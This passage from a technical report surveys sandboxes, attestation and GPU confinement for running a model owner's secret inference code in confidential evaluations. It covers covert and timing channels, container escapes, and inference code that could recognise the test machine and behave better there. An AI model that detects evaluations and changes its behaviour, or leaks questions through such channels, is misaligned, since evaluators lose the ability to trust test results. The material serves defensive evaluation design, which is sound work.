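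This accounting may have a weak point. It measures how much the output can change when one record changes, and limiting the length of each gradient controls this only if each gradient depends on a single record. Hostile code that receives 64 records together could write one record's contents into all 64 gradients, so the noise would hide that record less well. Running the code separately on each record would prevent this but would be slower.

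The sandbox's overhead depends on the model. With batches of 64 records, it added 44.3% to the training time of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, 8.8% to that of a six-layer image classifier, and 3.6% to that of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model further trained to sort news articles by topic. Across all models and batch sizes, the overhead ranged from 1.9% to 56.2%. Much of it comes from copying the model into the sandbox and the gradients out, so the percentage is smaller when the calculation itself takes longer. Larger batches produce more gradients to copy, and the image classifier's overhead rose to 18.0% with batches of 1,024.

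The team also trained RoBERTa-base in the sandbox on an H100 in confidential mode. With a batch size of 128, calculating the gradients took 93.9% less time than on 12 virtual CPU cores. However, the rules about networks, files and shared resources don't cover data that a process might leave in the GPU's memory.

Chen and colleagues exclude side channels and covert channels from their threat model, so an owner that also hosts the machine could probably still use the memory channel known from Google's advertising servers.

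### Serving answers instead of gradients

An evaluation would need a different barrier. Training still works with some noise in the gradients, but random changes to the words of an answer would spoil the test. The answers also go to the evaluator, whereas the gradients in CITADEL++ go to the company's own code. The service code can therefore leave the text unchanged, pad it to a fixed length and encrypt it for the evaluator. Noise might still be useful for anything the owner receives, such as a score.

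Starting a new process for every question would be slow, because each one has to load the model, and a large language model can take minutes to load. CITADEL++ reduces delays by preparing a pool of processes in advance. An evaluation could also load the weights before any question arrives, but each waiting process would need its own copy, and a GPU rarely has room for two copies of a large model. The evaluator might instead treat the whole benchmark as a single input and run it in one process, as it could with Ryoan.

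### Cabin and AMD's privilege levels

*Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) presents Cabin, which puts another barrier between the secret program and the guest kernel. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, from 0 (most privileged) to 3 (least). The processor records which pages of memory each level may read, write or execute. These levels are in addition to the usual division between the kernel and other programs.

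Cabin runs the untrusted program at a lower privilege level than the guest kernel, together with a small proxy kernel. The proxy kernel forwards the program's system calls to the guest kernel, which can refuse them. Even if the program takes over the proxy kernel, the processor keeps it out of the guest kernel's memory. The proxy kernel has about 11,000 lines of code, and Cabin adds a module of about 6,600 lines to the guest kernel.

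Switching between privilege levels is slow, so a forwarded system call takes several times as long as an ordinary one. Programs that mostly do calculations make few system calls, so this delay affects them less. Cabin slowed the processor benchmark suite Nbench by about 5% and the encryption library WolfSSL by about 10%. The prototype supports only single-threaded programs, and its tests did not include a language model or a GPU.

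The evaluator still has to trust the guest kernel, because Cabin only makes the kernel harder to attack. The filter also has to be strict, since a program that is allowed to write to a network connection can leak data without exploiting any flaw. An evaluator could adopt Ryoan's rule and refuse all system calls once a question arrives, but a multi-threaded model server would need changes to run that way.

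Cabin also needs the cloud provider's help. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems built on AMD's levels require changes to the hypervisor. Some cloud providers already use the most powerful level for their own management software, and a customer can't simply replace it.

### Erebor and the distrusted guest kernel

Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues built Erebor for Intel's confidential virtual machines. It removes the guest kernel from the trusted computing base. They consider a company that runs a secret program on customers' data, controls the guest kernel and may cooperate with the cloud provider. A monitor of under 5,000 lines takes away the Linux guest kernel's most dangerous powers. Unlike a system on seL4, which would replace Linux with a smaller kernel, Erebor keeps Linux and prevents it from reading the customers' data.

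Only the firmware and the monitor load at first, and the attestation report covers both. The monitor then scans the Linux kernel for instructions that could undermine the monitor, such as those that control the page tables (which determine the memory each program can reach), redirect interrupts or communicate with the hypervisor. If it finds one, it doesn't start the kernel. The owner therefore has to use a modified Linux that calls the monitor to perform these operations. The scan is simpler than Native Client's verifier because it only searches for forbidden byte sequences and doesn't need to work out where each instruction begins.

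The monitor also marks the page tables so that only it can change them. Linux still schedules programs and operates devices, but it can't give itself access to a sandbox's memory.

Each sandbox has private memory for the customer's data and everything the secret program writes. Several sandboxes can share another area, which might hold a model's weights. When the customer's data arrives, the monitor makes the shared area read-only and from then on stops the program if it makes a system call. A library inside the sandbox supplies memory, temporary files and threads. The program could take over this library, but the monitor would still block its system calls.

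The one exception is a special call that receives data or returns a result. The monitor pads each result to a fixed length and encrypts it for the customer. It erases the sandbox's memory when the session ends.

Zhang and colleagues tested Erebor with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. They had to change only a few tens of lines. This simplified extract shows lines that they removed and added:

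```diff
- printf("%s", token_str.c_str());      // show each piece of text at once
- write_logfile(output_ss.str(), ...);  // keep a log
+ output_buf.append(token_str);         // collect the answer
+ ioctl(dev_fd, OUTPUT, &output_p);     // give the whole answer to the monitor
```

The original program prints its answer piece by piece, which would reveal its pace, and then writes a log. The modified version gives the monitor the finished answer and keeps no log. If the owner left the logging line in, the monitor would stop the program when it tried to write the log outside the sandbox.

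The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, compressed to about 5 gigabytes. It translated text and wrote code with eight threads, and Erebor slowed it by 13.15%. Threads in such a program often have to wait for one another. A waiting thread can't have Linux wake it, so it has to keep checking whether it can continue, which wastes processor time. Across five workloads, which also included image processing and database searches, the average slowdown was 8.1%. Starting llama.cpp took 52.7% longer, but this delay would occur only once per evaluation. Eight sandboxes with separate copies of the model would have needed about 36 gigabytes of memory, and sharing the weights reduced this to about 8.

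Zhang and colleagues tested Erebor only with programs that run on a CPU. On the Intel system they describe, a device can access only memory that the virtual machine shares with the host, and Erebor keeps all sandbox memory private. A GPU therefore couldn't read the questions or the weights without further hardware support.

The prototype also lacks the design's protection against the kernel returning into the middle of the monitor's code, because Linux did not yet support the Intel feature needed for it. It passes data through a debugging interface instead of a network connection.

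Timing and hardware channels remain open. Zhang and colleagues suggest releasing results at fixed intervals to hide timing, as Ryoan's designers did. Erebor keeps private pages in memory permanently, but Linux manages the shared pages, which hold the weights, and llama.cpp caused about 1,800 page faults a second. A hostile program could probably send Linux a message by choosing which shared pages to access. The evaluator could close this channel by keeping the weights in memory too, if the machine had enough memory.

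### gVisor and microVMs

Cloud companies already have sandboxes for code they don't trust, so an evaluator doesn't have to use a research prototype. Google and Edgeless Systems use gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a program and Linux. The substitute runs as an ordinary process and handles most of the program's system calls itself. It can make only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, so many of Linux's flaws are out of the program's reach.

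A microVM gives the program its own Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine with few virtual devices. Hostile code that takes over this kernel still has to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. An ordinary container shares the host machine's kernel with everything else running there.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five such engines on one rented server, each as part of a product for running AI-written code. They checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that figured in earlier attacks and whether it could read 28 kinds of information about the machine. They also counted the vulnerabilities published in each engine over two years:

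| Engine | Type | Risky features in reach, of 14 | Machine details visible, of 28 | Vulnerabilities | Possible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| runc | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The study uses "leaks" to mean machine details that the sandboxed code can see. These leaks don't show that a program could send a question out. They matter a little in an evaluation, because inference code could recognise the test machine by a disk's serial number and behave better there.

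The vulnerability counts can also be misleading. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank libkrun on this measure, because its developers run no automated random-input tests and its lack of reported vulnerabilities may only mean that few people have looked for them. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had no published escapes until 2026. One of Firecracker's flaws is a memory error that nobody has publicly turned into a complete attack. Cloud Hypervisor's maintainers, however, warn in their notice that an attacker could use its flaw to escape completely.

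The container result is partly due to the product the team tested, which switches off Docker's usual system call filter. But three of runc's four flaws involved mistakes in setting up a container's private view of files. CITADEL++ also has to set up private file systems, so an evaluator should check its code for similar mistakes.

Updates can matter more than the choice of engine. The maintainers usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products were sometimes slow to adopt it. One product's default version of Firecracker was 399 days old. An evaluator can use attestation to refuse an outdated engine if it knows which hashes belong to current versions.

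gVisor is the easier choice for a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine, because AMD's confidential virtual machines normally can't start virtual machines of their own. The evaluator would still need to pass some requests through gVisor to the real driver so that the model can use the GPU.

### Extending attestation beyond launch

All these sandboxes depend on the evaluator knowing which software runs around the secret code. The attestation report for a confidential virtual machine covers its initial memory, which, as Chen and colleagues explain, usually contains only the firmware. The report therefore usually leaves out the kernel and the rest of the system, which the firmware loads from disk. It also leaves out anything that someone installs after logging in, a risk that the Gemini pilot's team had pointed out.

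CITADEL++ extends the report step by step:

1. The firmware contains the hashes of the kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options. Since the report covers the firmware, it also covers these hashes. During start-up, the firmware loads the three items and checks that they match. This method is known as measured direct boot.
2. The initial file system contains a program that enforces an access policy. The policy removes remote login and other management tools, and leaves only a few agreed ways to communicate with the machine. The hash of the policy appears in a separate field of the report.
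3. The policy lists the correct hash for each disk image that holds the service code. A Linux feature called dm-verity checks the data against that hash whenever a program reads it.

dm-verity can check one piece of a large disk without reading all of it. With common settings, it divides the disk into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128 and repeats this until one root hash remains. Three levels are enough for $128^3$ blocks, or 8 gigabytes. To check a block, the kernel only has to follow one path up to the root. If the host has changed the block, the hashes don't match and the kernel refuses to use it.

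This chain lets the evaluator check the sandbox, from the firmware to every file. It doesn't detect an attack on the running kernel, because such an attack changes memory but not the disk. It also doesn't cover anything the developers forgot to include in it.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private inference

Meta's developers forgot several such items when they built a system to summarise WhatsApp messages with AI. The system sends users' messages to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and the design should prevent even Meta from reading them. Meta wrote the software and operates the service, much like a model owner that hosts its own evaluation.

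The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four in detail:

| Problem | What an attacker could do | Meta's correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded settings after the attestation measurement | Use a setting called `LD_PRELOAD` to add hostile code, which could copy every message | Reject dangerous settings and unusual characters |
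| The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the kernel | Invent a device with access to protected memory | Check the tables during start-up |
| The system accepted the firmware's own claim about its security updates | Run old firmware with known flaws and claim that it was current | Read the update level from AMD's signed certificate |
| The attestation report contained nothing unique to the connection | Break into one enclave, then reuse its report and stolen keys on a fake server | Include a random number from the user's device in each report |

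An attacker could have exploited any of these flaws while the user's device accepted the attestation as valid. They would be just as serious in the software beneath a sandbox. For example, an owner that used `LD_PRELOAD` to add code to CITADEL++'s service program could read the user's questions before they entered the sandbox.

The false hardware tables show why it helps to distrust the guest kernel. Chen and colleagues list the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options as measured items but don't list the ACPI tables, so CITADEL++ may have the same gap. False tables might also deceive Linux in Erebor, but Linux can't give a device access to the sandbox's memory without the monitor.

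Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as low severity or informational. The auditors think that tests with deliberately faulty components and hostile inputs would have caught many of the problems. They also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce the virtual machine's disk images from source, which was also a problem in the Gemini pilot.

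An evaluator can't rely on an official certificate instead of such an audit. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, describes the technology as a useful extra layer of defence but notes that it lacks security certifications.

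## Confining GPU code with Honeycomb, WebGPU and driver filters

CITADEL++, Erebor and the other sandboxes described so far confine programs on the CPU, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs. An owner may count its GPU kernels among its most valuable code, and they may well have been part of the proprietary software that AVERI couldn't inspect in the Gemini pilot. Honeycomb checks the machine code of GPU kernels before they run. WebGPU, the interface through which web pages use a GPU, adds safety checks to kernels while compiling them. gVisor filters the calls that a program makes to the GPU's driver, without checking or changing the kernels.

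### How a server drives a GPU

To multiply two matrices, a model server calls a library such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which runs inside the server's own process with ordinary privileges. The library opens files that represent the GPU, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and sends requests to the driver with the `ioctl` system call. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) explains that most control requests travel this way, while data generally moves through memory that the driver makes available for the server to read and write directly.

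To start a GPU kernel, the library puts a launch request in a command queue, an area of memory that the GPU reads. According to *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the request specifies the GPU kernel, its arguments and the number of threads. Each thread runs the same instructions on its own piece of the data, and the hardware runs threads in groups of 32 or 64. Once the queue exists, the library can usually add requests without another system call.

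A GPU kernel makes no system calls. It has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, and can only calculate and access memory. Its exits are therefore fairly easy to list:

| Exit | What a hostile GPU kernel could do |
|---|---|
| Memory outside its own area | Write a question where the host or another program can read it |
| Leftover data | Leave a question in GPU memory for the next program |
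| Links to other GPUs | Write a question into a neighbouring GPU's memory |
| The CPU program that launched it | Return a question as an ordinary result, for the server to send out |
| Time and power | Run longer or work harder, depending on the question |

Checking the GPU kernels achieves little unless a sandbox also confines the server, because the server can read the question too. If the GPU can write anywhere in main memory, a CPU sandbox is also of little use. Direct memory access caused this problem for seL4.

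### What a confidential GPU protects

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and registers. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine agree on a key and encrypt everything they exchange over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

The GPU also signs its own attestation report. The verifier checks the GPU's certificates, queries an NVIDIA service for any that have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for the driver and firmware.

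Like other enclaves, a confidential GPU protects against the host but not against code already inside. Its attestation report covers the state of the GPU and its firmware, not what the server's GPU kernels do, so the evaluator still has to confine those kernels.

### Why CPU-GPU traffic is expensive

The announcements of the Gemini pilots quoted NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the overhead of confidential computing. Schambach and colleagues measured a much higher overhead with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one H200. They compared a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU.

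| Measurement | Extra time in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Between tokens, one request at a time | 73.9% |
| Between tokens, 64 requests at a time | 35.2% |
| Before the first token, 32-token prompt | 38.3% |
| Before the first token, 1,024-token prompt | 11.2% |

The model was small, the prompts were short and the Intel processor was a pre-production version, so a large model in regular use should do better. The table shows that the slowdown comes mainly from data transfers. The GPU calculates at nearly its normal speed in confidential mode, but it can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so each transfer must be encrypted and passed through a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that both sides can reach.

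Suppose the GPU needs time $t$ to produce a token, exchanges data with the CPU $n$ times while doing so, and loses time $\delta$ at each exchange. The overhead is then roughly

$$\frac{n\,\delta}{t}.$$

One hundred exchanges of 20 microseconds each add 2 milliseconds to a token that normally takes 10 milliseconds, an overhead of 20%. If a larger batch increases the GPU's computing time to 40 milliseconds with the same number of exchanges, the overhead falls to 5%.

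A server can also reduce the number of exchanges. Normally the CPU launches hundreds of GPU kernels for each token. With CUDA Graphs, the server records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200s. With recorded launches, confidential mode added 6.7% overhead. The researchers then attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activations, and the overhead rose to 33.4%. The tool works only if the server launches each kernel separately.

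In another set of runs, switching off the recordings without attaching the tool raised the overhead from 11.1% to 33.1%, so the tool contributed little. Switching them off had a larger effect on the running time, which rose from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds even without confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the confidential service used in the tests, but their explanation agrees with the measurements on the single H200. Evaluators that want to look inside a model should expect a larger slowdown than those that only read its answers.

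Intel and AMD have designed ways for a device to use a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, without bounce buffers. According to Schambach and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs don't support them yet. When they do, the overhead should fall, but confining the GPU's code will become more important because the GPU will be able to reach private memory.

### What Honeycomb proves about a GPU kernel

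Mai and colleagues designed Honeycomb for programs that share a GPU but need protection from one another. It applies the idea of software fault isolation to GPU kernels. Native Client added protective instructions to almost every memory access, whereas Honeycomb tries to prove in advance that the accesses are safe, so that most GPU kernels run unchanged.

Before a GPU kernel runs, Honeycomb's validator reads its machine code and checks that:

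- every memory access stays in a region where the GPU kernel is allowed to make it
- no instruction reads a register before the GPU kernel has put a value there
- every jump leads to the start of a block of instructions that the validator has examined

The GPU kernel can change only its program's private region of memory. Its code and arguments are in a read-only region, so it can't rewrite itself after passing the check.

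The following GPU kernel, simplified from an example by Mai and colleagues, fills an array with a number:

```c
void fill(int *base, int n, int b) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * 256 + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        base[i] = b;
}
```

The GPU divides the threads into blocks of 256. Suppose there are at most 128 blocks. Each number takes four bytes, so thread $l$ of block $g$ writes to the address

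$$\text{base}+4(256g+l),\qquad 0\le g\le 127,\quad 0\le l\le 255.$$

The highest of these addresses is $\text{base}+131{,}068$. Since a write there covers four bytes, all the writes fall within 131,072 bytes of `base`. The validator concludes this without using the test `i < n`.

The validator can't determine the value of `base`, because the server chooses it when launching the GPU kernel. The developer therefore supplies a precondition, in this case that `base` lies far enough below the end of the private region. Honeycomb checks the preconditions at each launch and rejects the launch if any fails. A malicious developer gains nothing by supplying a false precondition, because Honeycomb checks the same precondition at launch that the validator's proof relies on.

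This method works well for matrix multiplication, in which threads go through memory in regular steps. It fails for an access like `a[b[i]]`, where the index comes from another array that could contain any value. The developer then has to add an explicit check to the GPU kernel. The validator also can't handle some compiler optimisations. In one case, the compiler turned `-1-bx` into a single instruction that flips every bit of `bx`, and the researchers had to rewrite the expression so that the validator could analyse it.

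### The work and cost of using Honeycomb

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a gaming GPU. One was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Its 14 GPU kernels contain 1,768 instructions that access memory. The validator accepted all of them without added checks, but the developers had to supply 181 preconditions.

Training a small GPT-2 model with NanoGPT needed 1,529 preconditions and 44 added checks, mostly because the training code sorts data. Many preconditions only describe matrix shapes, and the team wrote a script to generate them. Getting PyTorch to use the validated GPU kernels was harder, and the team eventually changed the software that loads them.

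BERT ran 2% slower in Honeycomb, and NanoGPT's speed didn't change. The other applications ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Some ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. Validating all of NanoGPT's GPU kernels, which happens only once, when the program loads, took 162 milliseconds.

Launches could be more of a problem for a model server. Starting an empty GPU kernel took 25.06 microseconds under Honeycomb, compared with 13.15 on ordinary Linux. If a server launches 500 kernels for each token, the difference adds up to about 6 milliseconds per token. Recorded launches would avoid most of this delay, but Honeycomb would have to check the recording. Encryption also slowed copying between the CPU and the GPU from 10.63 gigabytes a second to 2.20.

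Honeycomb's users have to trust a little over 82,000 lines of code, including about 51,000 in the runtime of the Rust programming language and 12,299 in the validator. They don't have to trust Linux or its AMD driver, which together have about 1.5 million lines, because Honeycomb puts monitors between the driver and the GPU. While modeling how the driver should start the GPU, the team found five faults in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed.

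The measurements don't include every cost. In the prototype, the virtual machine that holds the GPU didn't yet use AMD's memory encryption.

### Checking secret GPU kernels inside the enclave

An evaluator can use a checker like Honeycomb's without seeing the GPU kernels, because the checker can run inside the enclave. Honeycomb's validator already does this, as part of a small security module that runs at the most privileged of the four levels in an AMD confidential virtual machine. The guest kernel and the application run one level below the module. Cabin uses the same four levels.

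When the application loads a GPU kernel, the security module validates the machine code and copies it into protected memory. The application can't write to the command queue, so it has to ask the module to launch GPU kernels, and the module launches only those that passed validation. As with Ryoan, the attestation report covers the public checker, and the owner's code can stay secret.

Honeycomb also stops the GPU from accessing main memory directly. Every copy between the two goes through a trusted GPU kernel that encrypts the data, so a hostile GPU kernel can't write a question into memory that the host can read.

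However, Mai and colleagues designed Honeycomb to protect applications from each other and from the host, not to protect a user from the application. The CPU part of the owner's server could still send any question it receives over the network, so an evaluator would need to combine Honeycomb with a CPU sandbox. Erebor seems suitable because it also treats the guest kernel as untrusted, but its ban on system calls would need an exception for launching validated GPU kernels.

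Moving the validator to NVIDIA's GPUs would be difficult because NVIDIA documents its machine code only in outline, whereas AMD publishes a manual for its GPU instructions. Other researchers have added bounds checks to PTX, a documented language that NVIDIA's tools translate into machine code. The evaluator would then have to trust NVIDIA's closed-source translator to preserve those checks, and Wasmtime's compiler bug showed that a translator can remove a protection present in the original code.

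Hardware could eventually do some of this checking. *GPUArmor* proposes hardware and software that together look up the start and size of each piece of memory when a GPU kernel uses it. Earlier schemes of this kind often needed a lot of extra memory or didn't scale well.

### WebGPU's bounds checks

A browser has a similar problem to an evaluator's, since it runs unreviewed GPU code from websites. Developers write this code in WGSL, a language with no way to refer to an arbitrary memory address. A GPU kernel can use only the buffers that the CPU program has attached to it, and it selects items by their position in a buffer.

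The position might still be too large, so the compiler adds a check. Suppose the owner writes this line:

```wgsl
out[i] = weights[j];
```

The compiler can turn it into something like this:

```wgsl
out[min(i, out_len - 1)] = weights[min(j, weights_len - 1)];
```

If `weights` has 1,000 entries and hostile code tries to read entry 5,000, it gets entry 999, the last one. This method also works for `a[b[i]]`, and the owner doesn't have to write preconditions. But the GPU must check every access unless the compiler can show that the check isn't needed.

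WebGPU also works outside browsers. Dawn, Chrome's open-source implementation, is a C++ library that a server could use. An evaluator could run Dawn in the enclave and accept GPU kernels only in WGSL. Dawn would compile the kernels there without revealing them to anyone. The evaluator would have to trust Dawn and the GPU driver's compiler, which turns Dawn's output into machine code.

### How fast language models run in WebGPU

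*WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much speed a language model loses by running in a browser. The paper compared WebLLM with MLC-LLM, which runs the same models as an ordinary program, on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 41.1 tokens a second in the browser, 71% of the 57.7 it produced outside it. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept 80% of its speed.

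The bounds checks account for only part of this loss, because WebLLM also uses JavaScript and WebAssembly on the CPU and different GPU kernels. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, measured the checks separately. They ran Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters outside the browser on four GPUs, with WebGPU's safety checks on and off. On average, the checks slowed the model by these amounts:

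| Stage | 4-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 14% | 23% |
| Writing the answer | 5% | 1% |

The largest slowdown was 42%, for processing the prompt on an NVIDIA RTX 5080. Generating the answer slows down less, probably because the GPU spends much of that stage waiting for weights to load from memory and can run the checks during that time.

WebGPU's missing features slow it down more than its checks do. On the RTX 5080, NVIDIA's CUDA was up to 10 times as fast as WebGPU at processing the prompt and up to 2.5 times as fast at generating the answer. Levine and colleagues think this is mainly because CUDA makes better use of tensor cores, the GPU's circuits for multiplying matrices. WebGPU has an experimental feature for these circuits, but stable browsers don't include it yet. The gap was smaller on other hardware, and on an Intel GPU, WebGPU without checks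 was faster than Intel's own software at processing prompts with 16-bit weights.

An owner would have to rewrite its GPU kernels in WGSL. The version by Levine and colleagues has more than 11,000 lines of GPU code and, unlike a commercial server, doesn't process many requests in one batch. WGSL also lacks some of the compact number formats that large models use. The model might give different answers when it runs on the rewritten kernels. On some Apple GPUs, Qwen2.5 produced incoherent text until the team switched part of the calculation to more precise numbers. An evaluator would therefore have to check that the WebGPU version behaves like the model that customers use.

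### Filtering calls to the driver

Most model servers use CUDA, and unlike WebGPU and Honeycomb, gVisor can run CUDA programs unchanged. gVisor normally handles a program's system calls in its own kernel, but it has no substitute for NVIDIA's driver, so a component called nvproxy passes the program's GPU requests to the real driver.

gVisor's *GPU Support* explains how nvproxy limits these requests. A program can open only three kinds of GPU device file and make only those `ioctl` calls that are on an allow-list. gVisor's developers drew up the list by running many GPU programs and recording what they needed. By default, a program gets the features for computing but not those for graphics or video. NVIDIA can change the format of the calls with any new driver, so nvproxy needs separate rules for each version it supports.

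The filter reduces the amount of driver code that hostile software can attack, but if a permitted call has a flaw, nvproxy passes the attack through. In a confidential virtual machine, the driver is part of the guest kernel, so an owner that exploited such a flaw could take over the machine meant to confine its code. In 2023, gVisor's developers noted that NVIDIA published moderately large batches of driver flaws every three or four months. They couldn't tell from the published details how many of these flaws a stricter filter would stop.

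A second filter, in the Linux kernel, is meant to limit the damage if hostile code takes over gVisor itself. It can read the number of an `ioctl` call but not the data in memory that the call points to. One permitted call, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, can issue any of a long list of commands, and that data specifies which one. The filter therefore has to allow all these commands or none.

nvproxy also doesn't inspect what runs on the GPU. GPU kernels and launch requests travel mostly through memory that the program shares with the driver and the GPU. gVisor's documentation says plainly that nvproxy doesn't validate the buffers the GPU uses for direct memory access, and that it adds no hardware isolation to what the driver sets up. If the driver gives a program too much access to GPU memory, nvproxy won't notice.

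NVIDIA (2026) claims that its sandbox, OpenShell, doesn't relax its restrictions on files, system calls and network connections when a program is given a GPU. These restrictions are useful, and blocking the network by default would have addressed one obvious gap in the Gemini pilot. But they apply to the CPU program and don't check what its GPU kernels do.

### The Container Toolkit flaw of 2025

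Before a sandboxed program can use a GPU, other software has to put the device files and driver libraries in place. Most people use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which does this with administrator privileges before the program starts.

In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a critical flaw in the toolkit. One of the toolkit's privileged set-up steps accepted settings from the container image, the package of files containing the program. Whoever built the image could use those settings to run code outside the container with the toolkit's privileges. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, and users who couldn't update could switch off the affected step. WhatsApp's private inference system had a similar weakness in how it loaded its settings.

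nvproxy can't prevent this kind of attack, because the toolkit does its work outside the sandbox and before any filter applies to the program. In an evaluation, the owner would normally supply the container image.

Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes two earlier critical flaws, also in the toolkit, that let a malicious image escape from its container in 2024. Edera's warning about container images is justified, though the company sells a competing way to isolate programs. Its complaint that NVIDIA's whole stack is closed is overstated, since NVIDIA publishes the source code of one version of its kernel driver.

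An evaluation could do without such a flexible tool. The evaluator knows in advance which GPU and driver the machine will have, so it can build a fixed disk image that already contains the device files and libraries, and include that image in the attestation. The owner would supply its programs and weights as ordinary files, and no privileged program would read them as configuration.

### Leftover data and timing

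A GPU kernel can leave data in memory or registers after it finishes. In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read what another had left in the GPU's fast local memory. Trail of Bits used it to reconstruct a language model's answers. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not NVIDIA's.

Honeycomb's rule about registers stops a GPU kernel from reading values that an earlier kernel left in them, but it doesn't cover local memory. The WebGPU standard goes further and requires memory to appear as zeros when a program first uses it. With CUDA, the evaluator's trusted software would need to clear the GPU's memory before the host gets the GPU back, and also between questions if each one has to start from a clean state. Clearing everything between questions would erase the weights, so the software would have to clear only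 the other areas and make sure the weights hadn't changed.

Timing is harder to control. *ShadowScope* (2025) cites a series of attacks through GPU hardware, going back to covert channels from 2017. It notes that defences often slow programs down a lot and stop only some of the attacks. Many of these attacks need a second program on the same GPU, or on another GPU connected to it, to measure delays in shared caches or links. An evaluator can prevent most of them by reserving the whole machine for the test.

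That doesn't help if the observer is the host, which can see when data passes through the bounce buffer and how much. A hostile server could signal through the sizes of its transfers, a method that Ryoan blocks for disk writes. At 1,000 bits a second, a 1,000-character question would take eight seconds to send. A GPU kernel could also signal by alternating between heavy and light work, which the host could detect with a power meter. Honeycomb's threat model excludes both timing and power channels.

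*ShadowScope* also describes a way to detect tampering by comparing a GPU kernel's performance counters and similar signals with those from known-good runs. This wouldn't help an evaluator much, because the evaluator has no trusted run of the owner's secret GPU kernel to compare with, and a GPU kernel that was malicious from the start would match its own record.

### Many GPUs, new code and closed firmware

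Honeycomb and the WebGPU projects ran each model on a single GPU. The largest models need several, and a GPU kernel can write to another GPU's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own. A validator would have to identify which addresses belong to which GPU, and the monitors would have to ensure that every linked GPU belongs to the evaluation. For servers without a protected connection to the GPU, Mai and colleagues describe a version of Honeycomb that blocks direct traffic between PCIe devices. This prevents leaks through that traffic but would also slow down a model that depends on it. Whether GPUs encrypt data on their own faster links depends on the GPU model and its settings.

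McCann-Sayles and Verma's example with eight H200s shows that a very large model can run in confidential mode at a reasonable speed, but not that anyone could confine hostile GPU kernels on those GPUs.

Many servers also create GPU kernels while they run. PyTorch, for example, can generate a kernel for a particular matrix size when it first needs one. Honeycomb can check new machine code whenever a program loads it, but something has to produce the preconditions automatically. WebGPU was designed for compiling at run time, which took one to five seconds for the models Levine and colleagues tested. The simplest rule for an evaluation would be to run public practice questions first, let the server generate all the kernels it needs, and refuse new ones after the secret questions arrive. The practice questions would have to cover every prompt length and batch size in the test, or the server might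 fail partway through.

The GPU contains small processors with their own firmware, which start the device and manage its memory. Honeycomb depends on the GPU to check that the manufacturer has signed this firmware. Honeycomb's designers found no public specification of how the AMD GPU should start, so they recorded what the driver did on a normal machine and treated that as correct. NVIDIA's attestation lets an evaluator confirm that the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. But the evaluator still can't read most of the firmware, so the evaluator has to trust the GPU's manufacturer, much as AVERI trusted Google.

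## How much can leak through answers, scores and timing

Even if an evaluator could close every exit covered so far, including those in the hardware, some information would still get out through the agreed interface. The owner usually learns a score, and the host sees when each encrypted answer leaves the machine and how long it is. Hostile inference code can influence the score, the timing and the length. The evaluator can't fully prevent this, but it can calculate the most that could leak without knowing anything about the code.

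### Counting outcomes

If an observer can tell apart at most $N$ outcomes of a test, the test can reveal at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits about the questions. One bit settles a yes-or-no question, and ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

This limit holds for any program. Suppose the owner, after seeing the outcome, guesses a secret correctly with probability $p$. Someone who hasn't seen the outcome could pick one of the $N$ possible outcomes at random and make the guess the owner would make after seeing it. They pick the right outcome one time in $N$, so they guess the secret with probability at least $p/N$. Seeing the outcome therefore multiplies the owner's chance of success by at most $N$.

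Take a test of 1,000 questions, each 300 characters long:

| What the owner or host sees | Number of outcomes | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
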